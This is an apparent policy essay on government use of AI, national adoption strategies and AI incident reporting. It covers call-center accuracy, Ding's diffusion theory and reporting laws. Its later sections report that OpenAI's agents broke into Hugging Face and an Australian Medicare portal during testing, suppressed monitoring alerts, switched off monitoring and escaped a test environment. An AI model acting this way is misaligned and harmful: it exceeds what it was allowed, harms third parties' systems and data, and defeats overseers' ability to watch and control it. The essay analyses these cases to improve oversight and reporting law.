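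In a briefing for a parliamentary committee, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), the Canada Revenue Agency put its call centers' accuracy much higher, at 94 percent, based on more than 130,000 reviews. It explained that the auditors had asked general questions, whereas about 80 percent of calls concern the caller's own account, where its agents do better. This explains only part of the gap. Even if agents got every account question right and 56 percent of the rest, the highest rate the auditors found, overall accuracy would be only about 91 percent. The agency's reviewers may have marked more generously, reviewed an unrepresentative mix of calls, or heard easier questions than the auditors asked.

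Experts quoted in CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) call it risky for the Canada Revenue Agency to turn to AI while its staff struggle to give accurate information. One reason to agree is that someone who knows the right answers has to check the chatbot's. But callers need help while the agency retrains its staff, so it makes sense to improve the staff's answers and the chatbot's at the same time, with outsiders checking the results.

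### What has to be in place first

GOV.UK Chat had an unusual advantage because officials had already published more than 80,000 pages of guidance for it to search. Other government data is in worse condition. Global Government Forum's *NAO identifies ‘weaknesses in getting basics right’ in UK government annual accounts* reports that audits of 17 major British departments found recurring problems with data quality and with changes to computer systems. Old records can also cause security problems. Copilot can search any file its user has permission to open, so the Government Digital Service warns that the assistant may expose files the user should never have been able to see. A department needs to correct those permissions before it turns Copilot on.

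Governments also need to be able to replace what they buy. The Canadian agency's telephone contract, awarded in 2015 for at least C$50 million over ten years, had grown to C$190 million by June 2025. By contrast, the designers of GOV.UK Chat made it easy to upgrade to new models. It began with the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Anthropic's Claude, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. Being able to switch suppliers also protects a service if it loses its model overnight, as foreign users of Anthropic's Fable did in June 2026.

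A contract should let the government test a model on its own questions before buying it and after every upgrade. The government should keep the test questions and the records of past conversations, or it will have to start again with each new supplier.

Staff need training in spotting mistakes. In the business department's study, 22 percent of diary-keepers had noticed Copilot presenting false information as fact and 43 percent had not. Some of the 43 percent may have missed it. People who spent at least two hours teaching themselves were more satisfied with Copilot, while the department's sessions made little difference. But satisfied users may not check Copilot's output carefully. Trainers could plant errors in AI-written documents and see how many each person finds.

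Human review has the same weakness. An official who must review 200 recommendations a day will probably approve most of them without much thought. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that oversight can be effective without a person taking part in every decision, and that the law should allow for degrees of oversight. A benefits office might let AI approve simple claims, have officials check a random sample, and require a person to decide every refusal. Staff would then spend more of their time on the mistakes that hurt claimants most, and the sample would catch some of the payments the office should not have made.

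People refused a benefit also need a way to challenge the decision. They should get the reasons in plain language, see the information about them that the system used, and be able to reach an official who can change the decision. If the person hearing the appeal sees only the AI's recommendation, they are likely to repeat any mistake it made.

A chatbot's advice is harder to appeal because it isn't a formal decision. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group warns that taxpayers remain responsible for following the rules and advises them to screenshot the answers they receive. The person told that no tax was due on the gift of a house could contest a later penalty but would have to show what the chatbot had said. The government could make this fairer by keeping a copy of each answer for the user and waiving penalties, though not the tax itself, for people who relied on it in good faith. The Government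 Digital Service hopes eventually to pass users to a human adviser within the same conversation, which would prevent some of these disputes.

### Does using AI help a government oversee it?

Building and testing an AI service seems to teach useful skills. The GOV.UK Chat team developed six criteria for judging answers, including whether they rely only on the guidance the system retrieved, and it studies records of failures to decide what to fix. People with this experience should be better at questioning a supplier's claims. But they are a small group of specialists, and their knowledge of chatbots would not be enough to judge whether a frontier model can break into a power company's computer systems.

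Everyday use probably teaches less. Some Copilot users in the business department had not read the security guidance, and some confused two versions of the product. Colleagues without Copilot knew little about its abilities and limits. This may be because using it teaches something, or because people who already knew about AI were more likely to volunteer. None of the three Copilot evaluations tested whether users became better at judging AI systems.

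Canada's experience suggests that an agency can run an AI system for years without learning to measure it properly. The tax agency once put the accuracy of its chatbot, Charlie, at 70 percent. It later told Parliament that it would have to review every transcript to determine exactly how many questions the generative version had answered correctly. It could have checked a random sample instead. If the true rate was near 90 percent, 400 answers would have been enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points.

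Outside auditors exposed the problems with Charlie, and Britain's auditors plan to do more of this work. The National Audit Office's *The NAO’s AI Strategy* (2026) promises independent assurance of how public bodies use AI, and covers the office's use of AI in its own audits. These plans do not yet show that auditors who use AI find more problems. To test this, the office could give the same faulty AI system to two groups of auditors, one with experience of using such tools and one without, and count the faults each group finds.

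Adoption could also make oversight harder. A government whose helplines depend on one company's model has a reason to avoid a dispute with that company, even when its regulators find something wrong. The government would be freer to act if it could switch suppliers.

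## Does wide adoption strengthen a country more than a lead in models?

Government offices are a small part of any economy, so most of the gains from AI must come from factories, hospitals, farms and shops. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who wants the United States to focus on spreading AI through its economy, thinks this everyday use also determines which countries become great powers. If he is right, even a government that cares only about national strength should put adoption ahead of a lead in models.

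### Ding's theory

A general-purpose technology, such as steam power, electricity or computers, keeps improving, has uses in most industries and makes other inventions more valuable. According to an IMF book review (2024), historians such as Paul Kennedy popularized the idea that a country becomes dominant by being first to adopt a disruptive technology in a few key industries, as Britain did in textiles and iron. A government that accepts this "leading sectors" theory will pick the most promising industry, pay for its research and try to stop the results from leaking abroad.

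In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that how widely a country uses a technology matters more than whether it leads in developing it. In a hypothetical economy, doubling productivity in a new industry that makes up 5 percent of output would raise national output by about 5 percent. A technology that raised productivity by only 15 percent across 60 percent of the economy would add 9 percent.

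As with electric power, the gains take decades to appear. Ding thinks some countries get them sooner because they have better "skill infrastructure", meaning education and training that teach large numbers of ordinary engineers to adapt a technology to their own industry. In Britain's industrial revolution, this included mechanics' institutes that held night lectures. A century later, Germany had the leading chemists, but American firms applied basic chemical processes, machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, and the United States became the leading economy.

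### Why Japan did not overtake the United States

In the 1980s, Japanese firms dominated several of the fastest-growing industries, including consumer electronics. The leading-sectors theory implies that Japan should have overtaken the United States, and many Americans feared that it would. But computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy. American universities had begun to train many programmers through computer science degrees, so banks, retailers and other service companies could hire people to computerize their work. In Japan, computers did not change services enough to raise productivity across the economy. The United States had a productivity boom in the 1990s, while Japan fell behind.

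The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* finds the chapter on Japan in Ding's book particularly effective because the expected change of leadership never came. During its rise, Britain both led in new industries and spread its technology widely, so it is hard to tell which advantage mattered. Japan led in new industries without spreading its technology widely.

Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debated the book in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable in the journal Asia Policy. David Kang's simpler explanation for Japan's failure to catch up is that it had too few people. By his estimate, Japan had about a third of the American population, so it would have needed about three times the American income per person to have as large an economy. He also blames a complacent political culture. Japan grew by only 0.97 percent a year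 between 1990 and 2019, and he thinks its unwillingness to reform is more revealing than its use of computers.

Ding replies that he measures power by the size and efficiency of an economy, and that Japan came close on both. In the early 1990s, its income per person peaked at about 85 percent of the American level and its total output at 71 percent. But these figures are inconsistent, because Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, and half as many people earning 85 percent as much would produce about 43 percent of American output. The 71 percent figure probably reflects the strong yen of the time. Kang is therefore right that Japan had little chance of becoming the larger economy. But population does not explain why Japanese incomes stopped catching up with American ones. Here Ding's theory and Kang's complaint about reform may describe the same problem, since service companies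 that resist reorganization will also get little out of computers.

### Can a government use the theory?

Daniel Drezner doubts that wide adoption strengthens a country more than a lead in models. He argues that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose, that the payoff comes decades after today's politicians have left office, and that Ding says little about who wins and loses from diffusion. Ding answers that researchers can estimate a technology's breadth early, for instance by counting how many kinds of patent mention it. He adds that leaders can also learn from his findings what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would enlarge the American supply of AI engineers.

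He concedes part of the point about politics. A few large companies will lobby for a subsidy for chip factories, but a course that teaches office managers to work with data helps thousands of employers a little each, so few of them will campaign to save it.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen object that Ding does not specify beforehand which training systems work, and so risks crediting whatever system the winning country happened to have. They also ask whether AI might be an exception to the theory because it replaces workers. Ding gives engineers a central role because someone has to fit a technology to each workplace. If AI systems could do most of that fitting themselves, a country with few engineers might catch up quickly, and access to the best models would matter more than access to the best computers did.

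### Horowitz and Kahn on American strategy

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, apply a similar argument to competition with China. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025), they compare AI to the combustion engine. Nicolaus Otto built the modern version in Germany in 1876, but the most prominent early carmaker was the American company Ford, because it had better ways of making cars. Horowitz and Kahn expect competition over AI to last a generation and warn that the United States could keep producing the most impressive models while other countries make better use of AI.

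Horowitz and Kahn begin their proposals with the government. They want AI training for all kinds of public employees, including training on the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much, and billions of dollars for computers and data systems, especially at the Pentagon. A government that uses AI successfully in large, complicated agencies would also show private companies how to do it. They cite estimates that more than 80 percent of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88 percent of pilots never reach production. Some of those failures are cheap experiments that were worth running, so the figures don't measure how much money companies wasted.

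The article's case against imminent AGI has aged worse than the rest of it. Horowitz and Kahn cited the shallow reasoning and poor memory of 2025 models and thought GPT-5 looked like a normal advance. A year later, OpenAI's models were breaking into the hardest simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. The case for adoption can still hold, because it needs only the weaker claim that a lead in models will not let one country shut out the rest. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three, even as Washington tightened its chip controls. A three-month difference in models will matter little to a firm that needs five years to reorganize its work.

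Horowitz and Kahn disagree with Ding about which country is ahead. Ding's book concluded that the United States was better placed, because it had more software engineers and its companies used more information technology. Horowitz and Kahn think China may lead in adopting robots. Both views could be right if China is ahead in factories and the United States is ahead in offices.

### Policies that help AI spread

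Training is the policy that Ding's history supports most directly. Wei and Solingen read him as recommending both a small group of world-class specialists and a much larger group who can apply what the specialists invent. For AI, the larger group would include nurses, accountants and machinists who know their work well enough to see where a model helps and where its answers are wrong.

Open government data lets a small company build a product without paying to collect the information. However, agencies have to remove personal details, and many keep their records in incompatible systems. A reliable electricity supply is useful whatever happens to AI. It also helps developers train larger models. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that some of the best policies for adoption would also hasten more advanced AI.

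Some firms hold back because they don't know what the law allows. Two American examples show how regulation can encourage a technology:

- *Electronic signatures.* A federal law of 2000 said that courts could not reject a contract merely because the parties had signed it electronically. Companies no longer had to keep paper copies for fear of losing a lawsuit. The law left out wills and eviction notices, among other documents.
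- *Drones.* Before 2016, a business that wanted to fly a drone generally needed an individual exemption from the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency then issued general rules for drones under 55 pounds. Operators had to pass a test, keep the drone in sight and normally stay below 400 feet.

The drone rules still limited what operators could do, but anyone could find out what the limits were. A hospital considering an AI system that reads scans would benefit from similar clarity about who pays if the system misses a tumor. That clarity will be harder to provide because the right answer about liability may differ between a scan, a loan and a self-driving truck, whereas under the signature law one answer applied to almost every contract.

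In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that much of what an organization knows is never written down, so each may have to learn how to use AI through its own trial and error. Small firms such as bakeries can't pay a team to do this, as a large bank can. Publicly funded advisers who visit many small firms could carry lessons from one to the next.

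Income support would help people who lose work to AI. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Brian Jackson (2026) treats such programs as a source of national strength, because a country that spreads AI without unrest will get more from it than one that provokes a backlash. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* says that Chinese citizens accept AI far more readily than Western publics do. Nobody yet knows how much income support would change Western opinion.

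### Three national strategies

The United States, China and the European Union all published plans in 2025 that promote the use of AI.

| | US AI Action Plan (July) | China's AI Plus (August) | EU's Apply AI (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main instruments | Fewer regulatory barriers, more infrastructure, rapid deployment | Computing power and data for large and small firms; goals for each industry | About €1 billion from existing programs; advice centers for smaller firms; measures for each industry |
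| Targets | No national adoption rate | More than 70 percent use of AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030 | A separate EU goal that 75 percent of firms use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030 |
| Approach to AI risk | Testing frontier models for national security risks | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Mainly the AI Act, a separate law |

China has the most ambitious adoption plan. The Wire China reports that Beijing redoubled efforts to promote AI use after Chinese models matched Western ones in 2024, and that it has shown no sign of starting a Manhattan Project for AGI. Horowitz and Kahn say China is also investing in AGI but clearly emphasizes applying existing technology. The 70 percent target is imprecise because a phone with an AI assistant and a factory reorganized around AI could both count as use.

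The results of adoption policy are hard to judge from the European figures. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 percent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024. But it collected the 2025 answers before the Commission launched its Apply AI strategy, so the strategy cannot have caused the rise. Because use was already growing, a further increase in 2026 would not show that the strategy had worked. The Commission could find out by comparing firms that received advice with similar firms still waiting for it.

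American figures need even more care. The Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services. In late 2025, it began asking about use in any business function, which includes writing job advertisements with a chatbot. The reported rate jumped from roughly 10 percent to roughly 17 percent, mostly because of the new wording, so treating the old and new figures as one series overstates the growth in adoption.

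User counts also don't measure how much people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. Hours are the better measure for Ding's theory, since a technology raises productivity only in the work people do with it. A 2026 Deloitte survey, which Jackson cites, found that almost a quarter of firms used AI agents at least moderately, but it covered only companies that already used AI, so the share among all firms must be lower.

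### Subtracting the cost of accidents

Jackson thinks countries should compete on net benefit, which is what remains of AI's gains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption. He borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complicated, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail in ways their designers never imagined. AI agents act quickly inside such systems. Jackson therefore expects damaging incidents to become routine, and countries that handle them well to gain on those that got the technology first.

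An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Two countries can each gain 100 a year from AI. The first starts at once but loses 40 a year to incidents, so it nets 60. The second starts two years later. It has better safeguards and backups, loses only 15 and nets 85. After *t* years their totals are equal when:

60*t* = 85(*t* − 2), so *t* = 6.8

The second country overtakes after 6.8 years, and after ten it leads by 680 to 600.

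Whether the runner-up overtakes the leader depends heavily on how much damage AI does. In Jackson's illustration, the runner-up overtakes with costs only 5 percent lower than the leader's, because he sets the leader's costs almost as high as its benefits. If the leader loses 95 of every 100 in benefits, a 5 percent saving nearly doubles the runner-up's net gain, and it pulls ahead in a little over four years. If the leader loses 40, the same saving raises the runner-up's net gain only from 60 to 62, and it needs 62 years to pull ahead. Jackson describes the costs of AI incidents so far as relatively modest, so for now his argument works better as a case for insurance against a more dangerous future than as a way to win.

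He adds that a latecomer can learn from the leader's mistakes and does not have to repay the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that American companies spend on development. However, AI incidents can cross borders. If the second country loses 15 in each of the first two years to accidents that began elsewhere, it overtakes the first after eight years instead of 6.8.

Jackson's illustration also assumes that neither country's costs change over time, and the invented example holds benefits constant too. These assumptions matter if an early lead compounds. Suppose the first country's net benefit grows by 3 percent a year because it invests its gains in better AI, while the second country's stays at 85. The second country never overtakes the first, though it comes close after 12 years, when its total is about 850 to the first country's 852. The first country also stays ahead if both countries'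 benefits grow by 20 percent a year, each from its own starting date, because the second country's better safeguards never make up for its two-year delay. Growth that fast is most plausible if AI begins to automate AI research.

The calculation would also fail if the lead were decisive. The second country's 85 a year depends on its ability to buy chips, trade and defend itself. If the first country turned its head start into the kind of military advantage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, it could cut its rival's income whenever it liked. Jackson sets aside futures in which the first mover gains a massive and lasting advantage, though he does not rule them out. His argument therefore addresses the worry about falling slowly behind, but not the fear of a strategic monopoly, which is the strongest reason to race.

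### A second race?

Many supporters of adoption still talk about winning. The Stimson Center wants the West to win through trusted deployment, and Jackson lists the adoption of AI across the economy as one of five races between countries, alongside the race for AGI. In Washington, this language has accompanied looser AI rules, as Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. President Trump rescinded basic safety reporting requirements for AI companies soon after taking office, and his AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", called for removing barriers to innovation. A government could also cite a race in adoption to justify rushing AI into hospitals.

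Hasty adoption can do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they already suspect an infection. A hospital with an adoption target would have had less reason to look for that mistake.

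Countries still face less pressure to hurry than in a race for a decisive lead. If French hospitals adopt a good diagnostic tool a year after American ones, French patients lose a year of benefit, but the hospitals do get the tool, which may be better and cheaper by then. Military AI is the main exception, because an army's strength matters only in comparison with its enemy's.

Individual firms have weaker incentives than countries to make AI safe. Even if a country bears most of the harm from its own unsafe AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a firm may not bear most of the harm from its own. Jackson imagines an agent that mistakenly orders thousands of a part instead of one, causing chaos for both the supplier and the firm that deployed it. A careful firm may also see little point in paying for safeguards if its suppliers have none. In the Deloitte survey, only one in five companies had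 a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

Governments could reduce this pressure by making firms pay for the damage their agents do to others, and by requiring simple limits, such as a cap on how many orders an agent can place per hour. They could also stop judging their strategies by the share of firms that use AI, since a careless installation raises that share as much as a careful one. Judging strategies by net benefit, as Jackson suggests, would require officials to know how often AI systems cause harm and how much that harm costs.

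## What can incident reporting tell governments, and does it work?

Officials know little about how often AI systems cause harm, because the companies that build and use the systems hold most of the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that governments should treat better evidence as a goal in itself. Researchers know very little, for instance, about how criminals use AI. Governments could fund research on such questions, tell researchers what kinds of evidence would help officials make decisions, and require monitoring of how people use AI and how it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor would also judge every AI policy, including rules on open models, partly by its effect on evidence.

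This approach suits a government that does not know which view of AI is right. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes such a government as facing an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early may lock in ineffective rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Prompt reports of small failures could shorten the wait.

Testing before release cannot supply all of this evidence, because testers examine only the situations they have thought of. Tests can also cause incidents. While OpenAI was evaluating its agents, they broke into Hugging Face and a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. A reporting duty that began only when a model went on sale would not have covered either break-in. After release, the developer is best placed to see what goes wrong, because outsiders don't have users' conversations. OpenAI, for example, uses AI models to search past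 ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, and to judge whether the chatbot had misbehaved.

### The aviation model

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

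The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA alerts the industry to urgent hazards and publishes reports without names. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

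A government designing a similar system for AI would face the same choices in less favorable conditions:

| Design choice | Aviation | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | Anything that may have reduced safety, including near misses | Nobody has agreed where an ordinary software error ends and a near miss begins |
| Who reports | People who saw it happen | An agent may act with nobody watching, so staff find the problem later in the records |
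| How fast | Within ten days, to qualify for the waiver | Discovery may take months |
| To whom | NASA, which is separate from the regulator | No comparable neutral body exists |
| Confidential or public | Public, without names | So few companies build frontier models that readers could guess which one was involved |
| Protection | A waiver of fines and license suspensions | AI engineers have no license to lose, but may fear for their jobs |

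Aviation also has compulsory investigations, in which the National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence from the airline and the manufacturer after a crash. Confidential reports add information about near misses to what investigators learn from accidents. A confidential reporting system for AI would have no such investigations to supplement, so it would depend much more on what companies chose to say.

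### Databases built from the news

The two best-known public collections of AI incidents are voluntary. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone, and editors check them and group them into incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically scans the world's news. The monitor separates incidents, in which AI led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have.

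These collections help people find precedents, so a hospital buying a diagnostic tool can look up how similar tools have failed. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the AI Incident Database draws on news reports, which do not cover a representative sample of failures. A chatbot that insults a celebrity will probably get more attention than software that wrongly rejects a thousand benefit claims. The number of entries may rise only because editors have become more interested in AI. News reports are also delayed when the people involved keep quiet. A database that relies on them could not have recorded the Medicare breach until the Australian prime minister announced it, 97 days after it happened.

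### What the laws require

Legal duties could reveal incidents that journalists never hear about. The main ones differ in what they cover and how quickly companies must act.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days in general; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | December 2027 at the earliest, after a delay agreed in 2026 |
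| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible remedies | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours | January 2027 |

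California defines reportable incidents narrowly. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the definition depends on dramatic harm. A developer must report if someone steals or alters a model's weights and harm follows, if loss of control of a model kills or injures someone, or if a catastrophic risk materializes. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

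One further category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increase catastrophic risk. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the company considered this a reportable incident.

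The public cannot tell whether incident reporting works in California because the reports are secret. CalMatters (2025) explains that people cannot get them through records requests. The governor and legislators can see them, but companies may first have removed what they call trade secrets. The state's first summary is due in 2027, so there is still no public evidence of how well companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The European reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied for longer, but there seems to be no public count of its reports either.

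### The Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions OpenAI's agents took between July 9 and 13, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents spent about two and a half days inside the company's systems and read five customer datasets that seemed connected to OpenAI's tests. Hugging Face reported no effect on other customer models or data.

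| Date in 2026 | Who learned or disclosed what |
|---|---|
| By July 13 | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and stops it |
| July 16 | Hugging Face tells the public about an attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its own agents were responsible |
| August 24 | Alabama's attorney general announces a subpoena for information from OpenAI |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a fuller account |
| October | California's attorney general serves an investigative subpoena |
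| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |

KQED notes that Hugging Face had shut down the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The first warning therefore came from the victim. A less capable company might have missed the attack or never learned who was responsible.

California said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody had died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, regrets that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would probably have covered the attack, because it would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of catastrophic harm, including cases where a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested.

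OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but now wants a stronger version of SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. Such conduct is a better trigger for reporting than a number of deaths, because officials can learn from a break-in that did little damage. To be useful to officials, the amendment would have to require developers to report this conduct as well as monitor for it.

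California's lawsuit rests on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation. No court has ruled on the claims.

After the attack, OpenAI said it was isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and monitoring agents more closely. California alleges that these changes were not enough. It says that on September 20 an agent in a training run got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI noticed within minutes but nobody intervened for another two hours. If this is right, OpenAI had improved its ability to detect incidents more than its ability to respond to them.

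### The Medicare breach

OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. The agent broke into a portal that publishes Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public material. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released after a senator asked for them.

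| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | The agent breaches the portal |
| August 11–12 | OpenAI discovers and records the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox for reports of security flaws |
| September 11 | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email in a daily check almost 36 hours later |
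| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-intelligence service |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| September 23 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York |

The prime minister's office heard about the breach 93 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to discover it and another 30 to report it, and the news then took nine days to move through the government. OpenAI said it spent the 30 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

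A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second of these delays. OpenAI would have had to report by August 26 under a 15-day limit like California's, or by August 14 under a 72-hour limit like New York's. Australia would have heard 15 or 27 days sooner, but still eight weeks or more after the breach. To shorten the first delay, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run, as OpenAI now proposes for California.

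The government's own delay was the easiest to avoid. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that officials checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. OpenAI's review had found activity on several other Australian government sites, so a central office open around the clock could have warned all of them at once. Government systems also failed to detect the breach, whereas Hugging Face had noticed its intruder within days. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wants to know why the government's systems missed the breach.

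No Australian law specific to AI appears to have required OpenAI to report the breach. California's reporting requirement would not have applied either, because nobody was hurt. Australia prohibits unauthorized access to computers. A taskforce is considering whether OpenAI committed an offense and whether the law suits cases where the intruder is an AI agent. Its findings will inform the AI safety legislation the government plans for 2027. Albanese said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company's protocols had fallen short.

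### What companies choose to disclose

On September 16, six days after emailing Services Australia, OpenAI published a voluntary plan for reporting misalignment, which it defines as behavior that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. It released six reports with the plan, none of them about the Medicare breach. One of the six cases dated from October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal.

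Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little investigation within 12. Complex cases, including many that affect other organizations, have no fixed deadline, though OpenAI promises an initial public notice as soon as possible. OpenAI says that the Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case, so the most serious incidents could take the longest to appear in full. There are good reasons not to publish details before a victim has fixed its systems, but OpenAI could send the victim and the government a few lines immediately and a full account later.

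California says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By the time of the lawsuit, the company had publicly reported 27 incidents. The larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and the two counts may use different definitions. Even so, the state, which has the power to demand answers, seems to have learned of about three times as many cases as the public had.

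Companies have little incentive to volunteer this information. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state's complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. A rival that had searched less thoroughly for incidents, or disclosed less about them, would have given prosecutors less evidence. OpenAI objects that California has singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents months late.

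Aviation's waiver suggests a partial solution. A law could stop regulators from fining a developer for an unintentional incident that it reported promptly, while imposing a heavy fine for concealment. Victims could still sue. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*), which is probably too small to change the behavior of a company as large as OpenAI.

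### Employees and the public

If a company decides not to report an incident, officials may hear of it only from an employee. SB 53 bans retaliation against some employees who disclose catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Luskin points out that the ban on retaliation protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors, consultants, outside auditors and staff in other jobs. An engineer who came across a break-in while fixing a billing system might not qualify. The European Union's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also protect contractors.

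The need for protection is real. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, though the state has not proved this in court. OpenAI's voluntary plan lets any employee flag an incident for investigation, but the company decides what to publish.

Members of the public can also notice failures that a developer misses, such as an agent that places the wrong orders or a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. Jackson's RAND paper includes a program called "See Something, Say Something for AI" among its measures for building resilience. The name comes from the campaign after the September 2001 terrorist attacks that asked Americans to report suspicious packages and behavior. Such a program would not depend on companies' willingness to report their own failures, and it could reveal many small accidents that newspapers would not cover.

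It would also produce many false alarms. Most people can't tell whether an AI agent, a human hacker or a broken website caused their problem. In the Medicare case, a serious report arrived among hoaxes in an inbox that staff checked once a day. A public program would need people to sort reports at all hours, and a separate line for developers and security researchers.

### What the numbers can and cannot show

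Even complete reporting would not show whether AI was becoming safer unless governments also knew how much people used it. If reported incidents doubled in a year while agents performed ten times as many tasks, the rate per task would fall by 80 percent. Aviation regulators can calculate such a rate because they count flights. AI developers have comparable figures but rarely publish them.

A crude rate can still mislead. More than 80 losses of control among billions of runs would be fewer than one in 20 million, but most of those runs may have given the agent no opportunity to do harm, and OpenAI's review may have missed incidents. A more useful rate would count only runs in which the agent had internet access and met an obstacle. OpenAI warns that its six published reports do not indicate how often misalignment occurs.

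Governments could estimate how many incidents they are missing by comparing a list of incidents reported by victims with a list reported by developers. Suppose victims report 40 incidents, developers report 60, and 20 appear on both lists. Developers have then reported half of the incidents that victims reported. If developers also reported half of all incidents, the total is about 120. The true number would probably be higher, because conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists.

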